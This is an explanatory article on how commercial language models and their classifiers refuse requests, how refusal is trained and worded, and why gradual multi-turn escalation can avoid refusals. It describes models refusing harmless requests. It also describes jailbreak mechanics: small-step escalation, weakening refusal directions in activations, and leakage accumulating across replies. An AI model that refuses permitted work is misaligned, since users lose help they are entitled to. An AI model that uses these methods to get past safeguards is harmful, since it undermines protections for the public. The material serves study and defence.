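# How commercial language models refuse requests, and how multi-turn attackers try to avoid refusals

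## What a refusal is and which part of a deployed system produces it

A refusal is a reply in which a language model, or the service around it, declines to do what the user asked. Language models are programs that generate text in tokens, which are units of about a word or less. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models through chat applications and through programming interfaces (APIs) that other firms use to build products. These systems answer most requests but generally refuse to help with malware or biological weapons. They also refuse some harmless requests that resemble those.

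Commercial language models are black-box models to nearly everyone who uses them. Users see the replies but not the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its internal states or the filters around it, so they often cannot tell what produced a refusal. The model may have written it because it was trained to decline, which is called a trained refusal. Or a safety classifier, a separate system that scores messages or replies for harm, may have blocked the exchange. The difference matters to attackers and testers because a prompt that gets past one of these layers may still fail at the other.

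### Turns, history and attacks

A conversation consists of turns, each of them one user message together with the model's reply. Before every reply the model reads all earlier turns again, and these make up the conversation history. Write mₜ for the user's message at turn t and rₜ for the reply. The history at turn t is then

hₜ = (m₁, r₁, m₂, r₂, …, mₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

and the reply is

rₜ = f(mₜ, hₜ).

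At the first turn, the history is empty and only the message counts. At the fourth, the model reads seven texts: three earlier messages, its own three replies and the new message. f is not strictly a function, because models choose tokens partly at random, so the same message and history can produce an answer one time and a refusal the next. The model may also read material the user never typed, such as stored memory, files and web search results. The classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable models check all of it, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, so a web page the model fetched can trigger a block.

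A refused message stays in the conversation history. On its page *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a classifier refusal, because continuing without a reset leads to further refusals.

A jailbreak is any way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic used nearly the same definition in 2026 when it proposed a scale for jailbreak severity. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. A multi-turn attack is a jailbreak attempt spread over several turns. In the notation above, an attacker who sends a single message controls only m₁, while one who sends several also shapes hₜ, including the part the model wrote.

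### One request through the layers

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announces the safeguards for its Astra model, lists three layers: refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic's list is similar but adds access controls, which are rules about who may use which capabilities. To see the order in which these layers act, suppose a user has spent three turns on network security and in the fourth asks for a program that breaks into someone else's server.

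A classifier may score the request before the model answers and block it if the score reaches a threshold. Google's Gemini API, for instance, rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the level at which blocking starts. The rating measures probability, not severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of "The robot punched me", which might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second worse. These adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but the protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, are always on. When an input check blocks the request, the user gets an error or a short notice instead of an answer.

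If the request passes, the model generates a reply, in which it may decline in its own words. The user sees an ordinary message, which may include a reason or an offer of something related. The typical wording has changed a good deal since 2022. Filters play no direct part in this kind of refusal. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes the company's filters as a barrier that prevents harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. A filter that blocks a reply gives the model no feedback.

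A classifier can also read the reply while the model is still generating it. Anthropic has used classifiers on both inputs and outputs since before the Fable models, according to its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. When such a check acts late, the reply breaks off partway, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the fragment. For a user who may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay the stream while it runs additional checks, so that no tokens appear if a check fails. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user first reads that the request needs additional safety checks, and then sees either the answer or "This content can't be shown", according to an OpenAI help page. Some newer systems use exchange classifiers, which judge the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Some also have a fallback, which passes the flagged request to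 a less capable model. In Anthropic's apps, a notice announces the switch and a label names the model that answered.

All of this happens within the turn. Offline monitoring happens later, without the user noticing, and looks for patterns across conversations. Any consequences apply to the account. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 models by risk, and an organization that repeatedly reaches high thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the organization loses access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI block one user without blocking the whole organization. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate procedure for suspicious cybersecurity activity. It includes temporary loss of access, human review and warnings before action against an individual user, and a way to appeal.

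Account measures can also change how the earlier layers behave. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that it assesses as higher risk. With certain GPT-5.6 models, a series of risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can lead to additional checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. Two people can therefore send identical conversations and get different results, so a fuller version of the formula is rₜ = f(mₜ, hₜ, a), where a is what the service has on record about the account.

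### How the interfaces report a refusal

People who use a chat application see sentences and notices. Developers who use an API also receive codes, which give more information about which layer acted. Some are ordinary web status codes, such as HTTP 200, which means the server handled the request successfully, and HTTP 400, which means it rejected the request as invalid. The main signals in the three companies' 2026 documentation were as follows.

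| Event | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block before any output | Error `cyber_policy`, or no tokens after a delay | Gemini API: HTTP 400 with `safety`, `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` or `blocklist`. Google Cloud: a `blockReason` for the prompt | HTTP 200 with `stop_reason: "refusal"` and empty content; HTTP 400 if the input fails validation |
| The model declines | Separate `refusal` field, or ordinary text | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
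| Block during or after generation | `content_filter`, possibly with partial text; `cyber_policy` can also arrive mid-stream | Gemini API: HTTP 400 with `safety`. Google Cloud: `finishReason` such as `SAFETY`, with the text removed | `stop_reason: "refusal"` after partial text |
| Action against a user | Error `identifier blocked` | | |

Anthropic attaches the most detail to a classifier refusal. A category field gives the policy area: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, or general harms. The field is empty when no named category fits. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so a developer who monitors only error rates will miss it.

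Some of the signals in the table are ambiguous. Google's code `safety` covers both blocked inputs and blocked replies, so a developer on the Gemini API cannot tell them apart, although the Google Cloud interface for the same family of models does distinguish them. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the model's own refusals produce the same stop signal as classifier blocks. *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals as standard text, distinct from the classifier's stop signal. But in a June 2026 billing guide, Anthropic stated that classifier blocks and model refusals both return `stop_reason: "refusal"`, and that the category shows which classifier acted. If the guide is right, the stop signal alone does not establish that a classifier was responsible.

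OpenAI's `refusal` field also leaves unclear which part of the system refused. The field exists mainly for structured outputs, a feature that forces replies into a preset format, which a refusal would break. OpenAI's API reference defines the field's content as a refusal "from the model", but its sample code for structured outputs describes the field as a sign that the "OpenAI safety system" refused the request. The field also misses some refusals. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *All "refusal" keys are null, even if refusal is true*, developers complained that it stayed empty when the model had declined, though one of them later saw it filled in a test with a strict format. This is thin evidence, but a program that counts refusals by this field alone will probably count too few.

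### What an outsider can infer

Researchers who test many companies' models need a method that works across all of these interfaces. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) sorts refusals by their form. An error refusal is an error message in place of a reply. A canned refusal is a preset denial, which the researchers identified by checking whether exactly the same text came back for at least a set number of different questions. Any other reply that declined to answer was a generated refusal. To find these, the researchers used a second language model to compare each reply with the Wikipedia page on the subject and mark it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

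The form of a refusal suggests which part of the system produced it. Noels and colleagues assumed that errors and canned refusals come from moderation rules outside the model, and that generated refusals come from the model's training. They asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and kept 156,486 replies, of which 3.3 per cent were refusals. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Canned refusals came from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT and, rarely, from Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. All 14 models produced generated refusals.

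The Gemini results partly support the assumption that errors come from filters. The researchers queried Gemini both with its adjustable safety filters off and with them at the default setting of the time, and errors were far more frequent with the filters on. But the two sets of replies came from different versions of Gemini, so the difference may not be due to the filters alone.

The inference is weaker for the other two forms. Training can teach a model to repeat one fixed sentence, and that trained refusal would then be counted as canned. The result also depends on where the researchers set the threshold for repetition, a limitation they acknowledge. The second model classified some replies as generated refusals that weren't really refusals, because the first model had merely never heard of the person or, in one case, because Gemini pointed out that two well-known people were called Michael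 Collins. The questions were also all single messages about politicians. The inference is harder in a long conversation, because earlier turns may have triggered the refusal and the latest message may be harmless.

A developer's own product can also hide which part of the system refused. Anthropic advises developers to write their own friendly message for users when a refusal signal arrives. Someone using another company's product may therefore read a polite, canned sentence from that company, while only the developer can see that a classifier block caused it. When OpenAI holds back a stream and then shows nothing, the user can't tell whether the problem was in the request or in the reply the model had begun to generate.

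What an outsider can establish depends on their access. An explicit code from an input filter is good evidence of which layer acted. A refusal in fluent, specific prose with no code most likely came from the model. A short stock sentence in a chat window is weak evidence of which layer produced it. Outsiders also cannot see how close an allowed request came to the threshold.

### Two rates

Tests of refusals measure two kinds of mistake. One is the false positive, a harmless request that a safeguard blocks or a model refuses. If testers send 2,000 harmless requests, and the classifiers block 30 and the model refuses another 10, the false positive rate is 40 out of 2,000, or 2 per cent. At that rate, a service that handled a million harmless requests a day would turn away 20,000.

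Some of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers with a safety margin, so they block some requests that are probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. The error rate also differs by subject, and Anthropic's pricing reflects this. As of September 2026, it charged for refusals that arrived before any output only in the categories where it measured few false positives, which were biology, competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. It did not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity.

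The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which a test obtained a harmful answer. For example, a test might run five conversations for each of 50 goals, or 250 in all. If 20 conversations end in a harmful answer and cover 15 different goals, the attack success rate is 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent. The share of conversations that end in a harmful answer is 20 out of 250, or 8 per cent. More attempts per goal can raise the attack success rate but never lower it, so a reported rate means little without the number of attempts per goal.

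## 2022 to 2026: how refusal was trained into models and how its wording changed

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it declines requests inconsistently. Companies teach it to decline in a later phase called post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic both published methods for this in 2022, and most later methods follow the same order. The model first imitates example replies, and training then adjusts it according to judgments of which replies are better. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) summarizes this sequence.

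### Learning from preferences

For the imitation stage, the company collects prompts and the replies it wants. When a prompt is harmful, the example reply is a refusal. Training changes the weights so that each example reply becomes more probable after its prompt. The model learns the form of a refusal, but the examples cover only a tiny fraction of what users will ask.

The next stage uses comparisons. People read two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score R. In the standard formulation, the probability that people prefer reply a to reply b is

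P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

Suppose a user asks for help with a burglary, and the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2 and a set of instructions a score of 0. The model then predicts that people would choose the refusal 88 per cent of the time. If the user asks how to change the lock on their own door, the instructions should score higher than the refusal.

In the last stage, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

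Yuan and colleagues note that a model will refuse harmless requests if the judgments put too much weight on harmlessness, and will give unsafe detail if they put too much weight on helpfulness.

### Learning from written principles

Having people compare replies takes a lot of labour, and the comparisons don't record why one reply was better. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, starts from a written list of principles. A model uses the list to criticize and compare replies, and its judgments replace much of the human labelling.

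For GPT-4, OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards, which divide a safety policy into clauses and score a reply on each one. A clause might cover whether the reply apologizes or lectures the user. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, OpenAI's short public account of the work by Yuan and colleagues, describes these rewards as a way to trade off helpfulness and safety.

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, learned from the policy text more directly. The method, deliberative alignment, has these steps:

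1. The developers take a safety-related prompt and add the written policy for its category, with an instruction to consult the policy.
2. A reasoning model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. Another model, which also has the policy, checks the answer, and the developers discard unsafe ones.
4. The model in training learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the original prompt alone, without the policy text.
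5. Reinforcement learning then refines the behaviour.

After step 4 the model can reason about a policy that nobody has shown it in the conversation.

### Why the result is a tendency

All of these methods change the model's weights, which makes a refusal more or less probable for a given message and history, rather than installing a rule that decides the outcome. Even a model that recalls its policy does so by generating text, and it may recall or apply the policy badly. A fixed rule about a certain kind of information would give the same result however the user phrased the question, but whether a trained model refuses often depends on the phrasing.

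Yuan and colleagues give an example of two prompts to o3 for the same technical information about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-sentence refusal to the other, which was slightly more suggestive of harm. Training had taught the model to judge the user's apparent intention, and the difference in wording changed that judgment.

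*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this sensitivity to wording across 20 models. Each of its 115 sets of prompts contains a benign, a malicious and a dual-use version of one task. The dual-use version, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, comes in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, the replies were safe for all five wordings in 53 per cent of the sets, unsafe for all five in 21 per cent, and mixed in 25 per cent. Chance probably accounts for part of the variation between wordings, because most of the models ran with their usual randomness.

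The researchers also showed each model the dual-use prompts that had drawn unsafe replies and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognized the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so they could identify an appropriate response even though they had given unsafe detail when they first replied.

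Refusals also vary with the people a request mentions, not only with the harmful act. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, into 800 templates for hateful or demeaning requests. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

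Refusal rates differed by targeted group in nearly every comparison. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often when requests targeted Jews or Muslims and least often when they targeted Taoists. Among nationalities, requests targeting Mexicans were among the three most refused in every model, while those targeting Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least refused. The models complied most readily with requests that targeted heterosexual people. They also complied more with requests that targeted men or women than with those that targeted transgender people, except that GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender (p = 0.087).

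Khorramrouz and Levy then sent another 9,600 prompts that combined two groups, as in "Mexican men". When models often refused prompts about one of the groups and rarely refused prompts about the other, they generally refused the combination about as often as they refused the first group alone. On average, the models wrote longer refusals when the target was men.

The figures for full refusals are fairly reliable because the automatic classification agreed closely with human labels, but it was much worse at separating full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer. The researchers ran each prompt once, in English, on models from 2024, so the ranking of groups may not hold for current systems. They didn't investigate why responses differed between groups. Switching Gemini's adjustable filter from off to its most lenient blocking level didn't significantly change the mix of responses, so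 that filter explains little of the pattern. Uneven coverage of groups in the training examples is a plausible explanation, but nobody outside the companies can check this for closed models.

### Refusal in the model's activations

Researchers can also look for refusal inside models whose weights are public. While a model processes a prompt, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of changing the numbers together in fixed proportions.

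In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal tracked a single direction in the models' internal activations. When they strengthened the signal along that direction, models refused even harmless requests, and when they weakened it, models refused fewer harmful ones. This suggested that all the different refusals users see depend on one simple internal feature.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) presents a more complicated picture of refusal. The researchers studied three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 11 sets of prompts that models tend to decline. Some sets contained harmful requests. Others contained prompts that were too vague to answer, required abilities the model lacks, or treated it as a person with a body. One set consisted of harmless prompts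 that models wrongly refuse. The researchers derived one direction for each set by comparing its average activations with those for harmless prompts.

They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for vague or impossible requests.

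The researchers then strengthened each direction in turn and measured how often the model refused. They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. Strengthening any of the directions in Gemma made it refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones, so refusals increased without distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones any better.

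Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, since directions can hardly differ when the model refuses almost everything. At weaker settings, the directions still produced broadly the same trade-off, although those from outside the safety categories took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception, raising refusals of harmful prompts to only 65 per cent in Llama and leaving them at 50 per cent in Qwen.

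The directions differed much more in the style of refusal they produced. One made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it reply briefly that it did not understand. Directions from two of the safety datasets produced moral judgments and professional disclaimers, or warnings about danger and illegality. To find out why, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. They found a small core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of others that went with particular styles or subjects.

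It is unclear whether this holds for the much larger commercial models, whose activations outsiders can't see. Some of their developers now use probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, as safeguards. For the small models, the results suggest that whether a model refuses is partly separate from how it words the refusal. If so, training could change the wording a lot without changing the refusal rate much.

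### How refusals are worded

The most detailed study of refusal wording is *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026). Li, Wang and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 model configurations and collected 3,200 responses. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm, with 132 taken from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and 68 from a collection of real user conversations. Four of the configurations are reasoning modes of models also tested without reasoning, so the study covers 12 distinct models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen.

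The taxonomy has three layers:

- **Action.** The response complies fully, complies partially or does not comply. Only the content counts. If a model announces a refusal and then supplies what the user asked for, it has complied.
- **Reason given.** A refusal may state no reason, which makes it a bare refusal. It may claim that the model lacks the ability, refer to the company's rules, or appeal to ethics, harm or the law.
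- **Manner.** A refusal is explicit if it directly says no, and implicit if the user has to infer it. The researchers also recorded 11 features that can accompany it, including an apology, hedging, sympathy, a judgment that the request is wrong, an offer of other help, and other help actually given in the same reply.

Two of the researchers coded 100 responses by hand and agreed completely on the first two layers. GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. On the hand-coded responses, it matched the human label for 95 per cent of actions and 94 per cent of reasons. It was less dependable on some features of manner, such as whether a reply presented an alternative as morally better, where agreement was 81 per cent.

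The models complied with 21 per cent of the prompts (17 per cent fully and 4 per cent partially). A filter at the interface blocked another 2 per cent, and the models themselves did not comply with the remaining 77 per cent. Compliance ranged from 8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 38 per cent for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode. Models declined 95 per cent of prompts about violent crime but only 47 per cent of requests for specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice.

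Among the refusals that models wrote themselves, 70 per cent gave an ethical reason, 23 per cent gave no reason, 6 per cent referred to company rules and 1 per cent referred to a lack of ability. These labels describe the stated reason, which doesn't establish what caused the refusal. A model that cites ethics may be reproducing a pattern from its training examples.

Nine in ten refusals were explicit, and none of the 16 models hedged. In many refusals, the model told the user that the request was wrong. In 55 per cent, it offered some other kind of help, and in 39 per cent it gave substantive help of that kind, such as advice on securing one's own account in reply to a request to break into someone else's.

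Li and colleagues object to some of this moral language. Even on suicide and self-harm, where refusals were the most sympathetic, about 40 per cent contained a judgment that the request was wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Some refusals of violent or sexual requests expressed concern in a way that implied the user was mentally ill. The study examined only the text of the replies, so it can't show how users reacted, but earlier user studies it cites found that people rate brief denials as more frustrating and less useful than replies that inform or redirect them.

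### Older and newer models

GPT-4o, from 2024, had the most uniform refusals. Li and colleagues counted 144 bare refusals from it (145 by another count in the same paper), and 72 per cent of them were identical. The usual text was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B, also from 2024, had its own stock sentence. Because Llama's weights are public, that sentence most likely came from training, although Noels and colleagues, using their method, would probably have attributed it to a filter.

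Newer models from the same companies refuse at similar rates but in different words. The table shows how many refusals each model wrote to the 200 prompts and what share of those refusals had each feature.

| | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5.3 (2026) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 157 | 176 | 175 | 169 | 159 |
| No reason given | 92% | 23% | 9% | 1% | 8% |
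| Ethical reason | 8% | 73% | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| Apology | 94% | 40% | 4% | 40% | 0% |
| Judges the request to be wrong | 4% | 55% | 61% | 88% | 78% |
| Offers other help | 4% | 52% | 85% | 76% | 56% |
| Gives other help in the same reply | 7% | 66% | 39% | 42% | 35% |

Apologies nearly disappeared from the refusals of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, had apologized in more than 90 per cent of its refusals, a rate similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI's refusals changed from a bare apology to an ethical explanation with an offer of help, whereas Opus 3's already included moral judgments of the request. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the companies dropped apologies deliberately or as a side effect of training for something else.

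A second collection in August 2026, with 262 prompts, some of them new, and 13 of the same models, produced nearly the same profiles. They differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points per feature, so the large changes in the table are very unlikely to be due to the choice of prompts. Model size and reasoning had no consistent effect. Qwen3-32B apologized in 61 per cent of its refusals and Qwen3-8B in 14 per cent, but the two Llama models barely differed.

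### Safe completions

A high share of GPT-5's refusals included other help, which fits a change OpenAI made to its training in 2025. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer or refuse. That works well for plainly malicious requests but badly for dual-use questions in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be harmless but a detailed one may be dangerous. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give safe completions, which help as far as is safe and leave out the harmful detail.

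The imitation stage works as it does in deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three responses. It answers directly if the request is harmless. It gives general, non-operational guidance if the policy restricts the subject without forbidding it. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning. Each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

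r = h × s.

A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by helping indirectly, for example with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. In an example with invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) gets a reward of 0, a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) gets 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets 0.6. Training with this reward makes the model less likely to give bare refusals.

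The formula can also give a slight policy violation a higher reward than the fully safe reply. An answer that violates the policy slightly might have s = 0.8 and h = 1, for a reward of 0.8, which is more than the safe reply receives. How often this happens depends on how much the scoring model lowers s for small violations.

OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Previously, models were supposed to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, a reply is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may therefore give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not actionable instructions. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

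Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. They compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways, the experimental pair is better evidence about the method. In that pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, with a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

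In the experimental pair, the helpfulness of safe replies to malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how the scale works, since it gives a bare refusal one point and a reply with safety education two points. The unsafe replies that remained were also less severe. In a test with 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

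Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Their ratings are a useful check because OpenAI had just redefined what counted as unsafe. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's replies safe and 85 per cent of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3 in 32 per cent. The safety figures for the experimental pair were closer, at 90 and 87 per cent. The evidence for greater helpfulness is therefore stronger than the evidence for greater safety.

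Other researchers have taken up the idea. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that 524 examples about self-harm were enough to teach a model the pattern for that subject. *ALTSTEER* (2026) makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. But the behaviour did not carry over easily to every setting. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle images as well as text, the GPT-5 family had the highest average rate of safe completion, at only 7.9 per cent.

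### What a partial answer can reveal

The main objection to safe completions is that a partial answer, unlike a bare refusal, may still contain harmful information. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, claimed that safe completions prevented unsafe output less well than refusals had, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). The group's researchers gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and illegal substances. They judged 63 of 120 replies from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from GPT-4o to be harmful, the news site Futurism reported.

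A difference of 11 replies in 120 could easily be due to chance. The test also doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's results, which concerned other subjects and compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. Chance is a less likely explanation for the group's finding, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, that GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the risky conversation in 99 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 9 per cent. The group also complained that GPT-5 often placed its warnings beside the risky content.

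OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* states that this work led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI both set this standard and measured the result, and the figure does not compare safe completions with refusals.

Uppaal and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They sorted replies to dual-use prompts by the kind of help they gave, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether each was safe. General answers that stayed on the risky subject were unsafe 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for direct answers to the original request. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still explain how something works or where it is vulnerable. Replies that turned the request into a safer task and gave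 concrete help with it were unsafe only 19 per cent of the time.

The exact percentages are uncertain. On dual-use prompts, the automatic harm scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, more than the human raters differed from one another. The figures are also averages over 20 models, many of which did not have OpenAI's training. Still, the large gap between 58 and 19 per cent suggests that a safe completion works better when it changes the task than when it only leaves out detail.

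All these tests evaluated replies one at a time. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) had already described how harmful information can accumulate across replies that each look safe. If a safeguard limits the expected leak from each reply to ε, the limit for k replies is kε plus a term for what the replies reveal in combination. Twenty replies within the limit could therefore reveal twenty times as much as a single reply is allowed to, and possibly more if they build on one another.

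## 2024 to 2025: why a sudden rise in harmfulness draws a refusal and a gradual one may not

Escalation changes both the new message and the conversation history that the model reads with it. If a user asks two ordinary questions and then openly asks for something that the developer trained the model to decline, the third message alone will probably draw a refusal. If the user works toward the same goal in small steps, no message stands out, because each asks for only slightly more than the model has just given.

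*How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (2024) explains that Microsoft's filters could not at first detect this kind of gradual attack, because no single message was a threat and keywords did not reveal it. Each request also followed from the model's previous reply, so little in it would trigger a refusal. The attack became significantly less effective when Microsoft applied its existing detectors to the earlier conversation as well, without otherwise changing them. The company gave no figures, but the result suggests that much of the evidence of harm lay in the conversation as a whole.

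### Resemblance to refused requests

Refusal training pairs openly harmful requests with refusals, so a new message that resembles those requests is likely to be refused too. The resemblance can be superficial. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, and varied only the form of the safety replies. After training on replies that began with a stock refusal and then gave a reason, the Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and answered only 39 per cent of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. After training on replies that gave only the reason, it answered 71 per cent. Both versions complied with only 2 to 6 per cent of harmful requests.

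Another experiment tied the effect to single words. Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training replies whose prompts contained a chosen word, such as "shoot". The model trained with refusals for "shoot" answered 72 per cent of harmless questions containing that word, compared with 88 per cent for a model trained without stock refusals. Its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" barely changed, though it also answered fewer questions about money. Repeating the experiment with each of the other four words produced the same kind of drop. Each word had 50 test questions, so some of these differences amount to only a few answers.

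Commercial models have had far more training than this and probably depend less on single words. They still respond to suggestive wording, as o3 did with the two fireworks prompts. An abrupt, openly harmful message tends to contain such wording, but a message only slightly more harmful than the last may not.

A harmless opening does little to hide a sudden jump to a harmful request. *ALTSTEER* tested openly harmful requests that followed one harmless question on the same subject and the model's reply. A refusal signal appeared in the model's activations for 89.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 93.0 per cent when the same requests opened the conversation. The test added only one exchange, so it shows little about longer conversations.

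Xiong, Li and colleagues reported in *TROJail* (December 2025) that moderately harmful intermediate messages helped an attack, while very harmful ones triggered refusals and made it fail. This is the most direct evidence that escalation can be too steep. But the main results come from four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so extending the finding to commercial systems, which often have separate filters as well, is only an inference.

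### How the history changes the same answer

The conversation history can also change how a model represents an answer internally. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful content.

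The researchers first recorded the model's activations for 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn exchanges. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate on examples it had not seen. They then took five conversations in which a multi-turn attack had succeeded, kept the final answer word for word, and varied how many of the preceding turns the model read with it.

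As the researchers added turns, the classifier generally labelled fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn, though one of the five conversations did not follow this pattern. When the researchers replaced the history with a direct statement of the harmful aim, the hardened model's representation of the same answer was much closer to its representations of the harmful examples. The answer's wording never changed, so the difference must have come from the text before it.

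Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this is why the model keeps complying. Each message lacks an explicitly harmful context, so the model treats the exchange as benign, and by the last turn it has everything it needs to give the harmful answer. The result was almost the same when the whole conversation was sent as a single user message, so the effect apparently came from the accumulated text and didn't depend on the model having written part of it.

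The explanation is plausible, but the study is small, covering five successful attacks on one model from 2024 and its hardened version. The classifier was trained only on single turns, so longer input might shift its results whatever the subject. A comparison with equally long but unrelated conversations would help rule that out. The study also measured how the model represents a harmful answer it has already given, which isn't quite the same as how it decides whether to give one.

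Models also tend to stay close to what they have already written. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) describes this in multi-turn conversations generally. A second model, GPT-4o, compared each final answer with the preceding reply and rated most as strongly similar. The tendency persisted when the earlier reply was wrong, so errors spread from turn to turn. If it also applies to safety, a model may keep complying after it has partly complied, or keep refusing after a refusal.

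### A refusal already in the history

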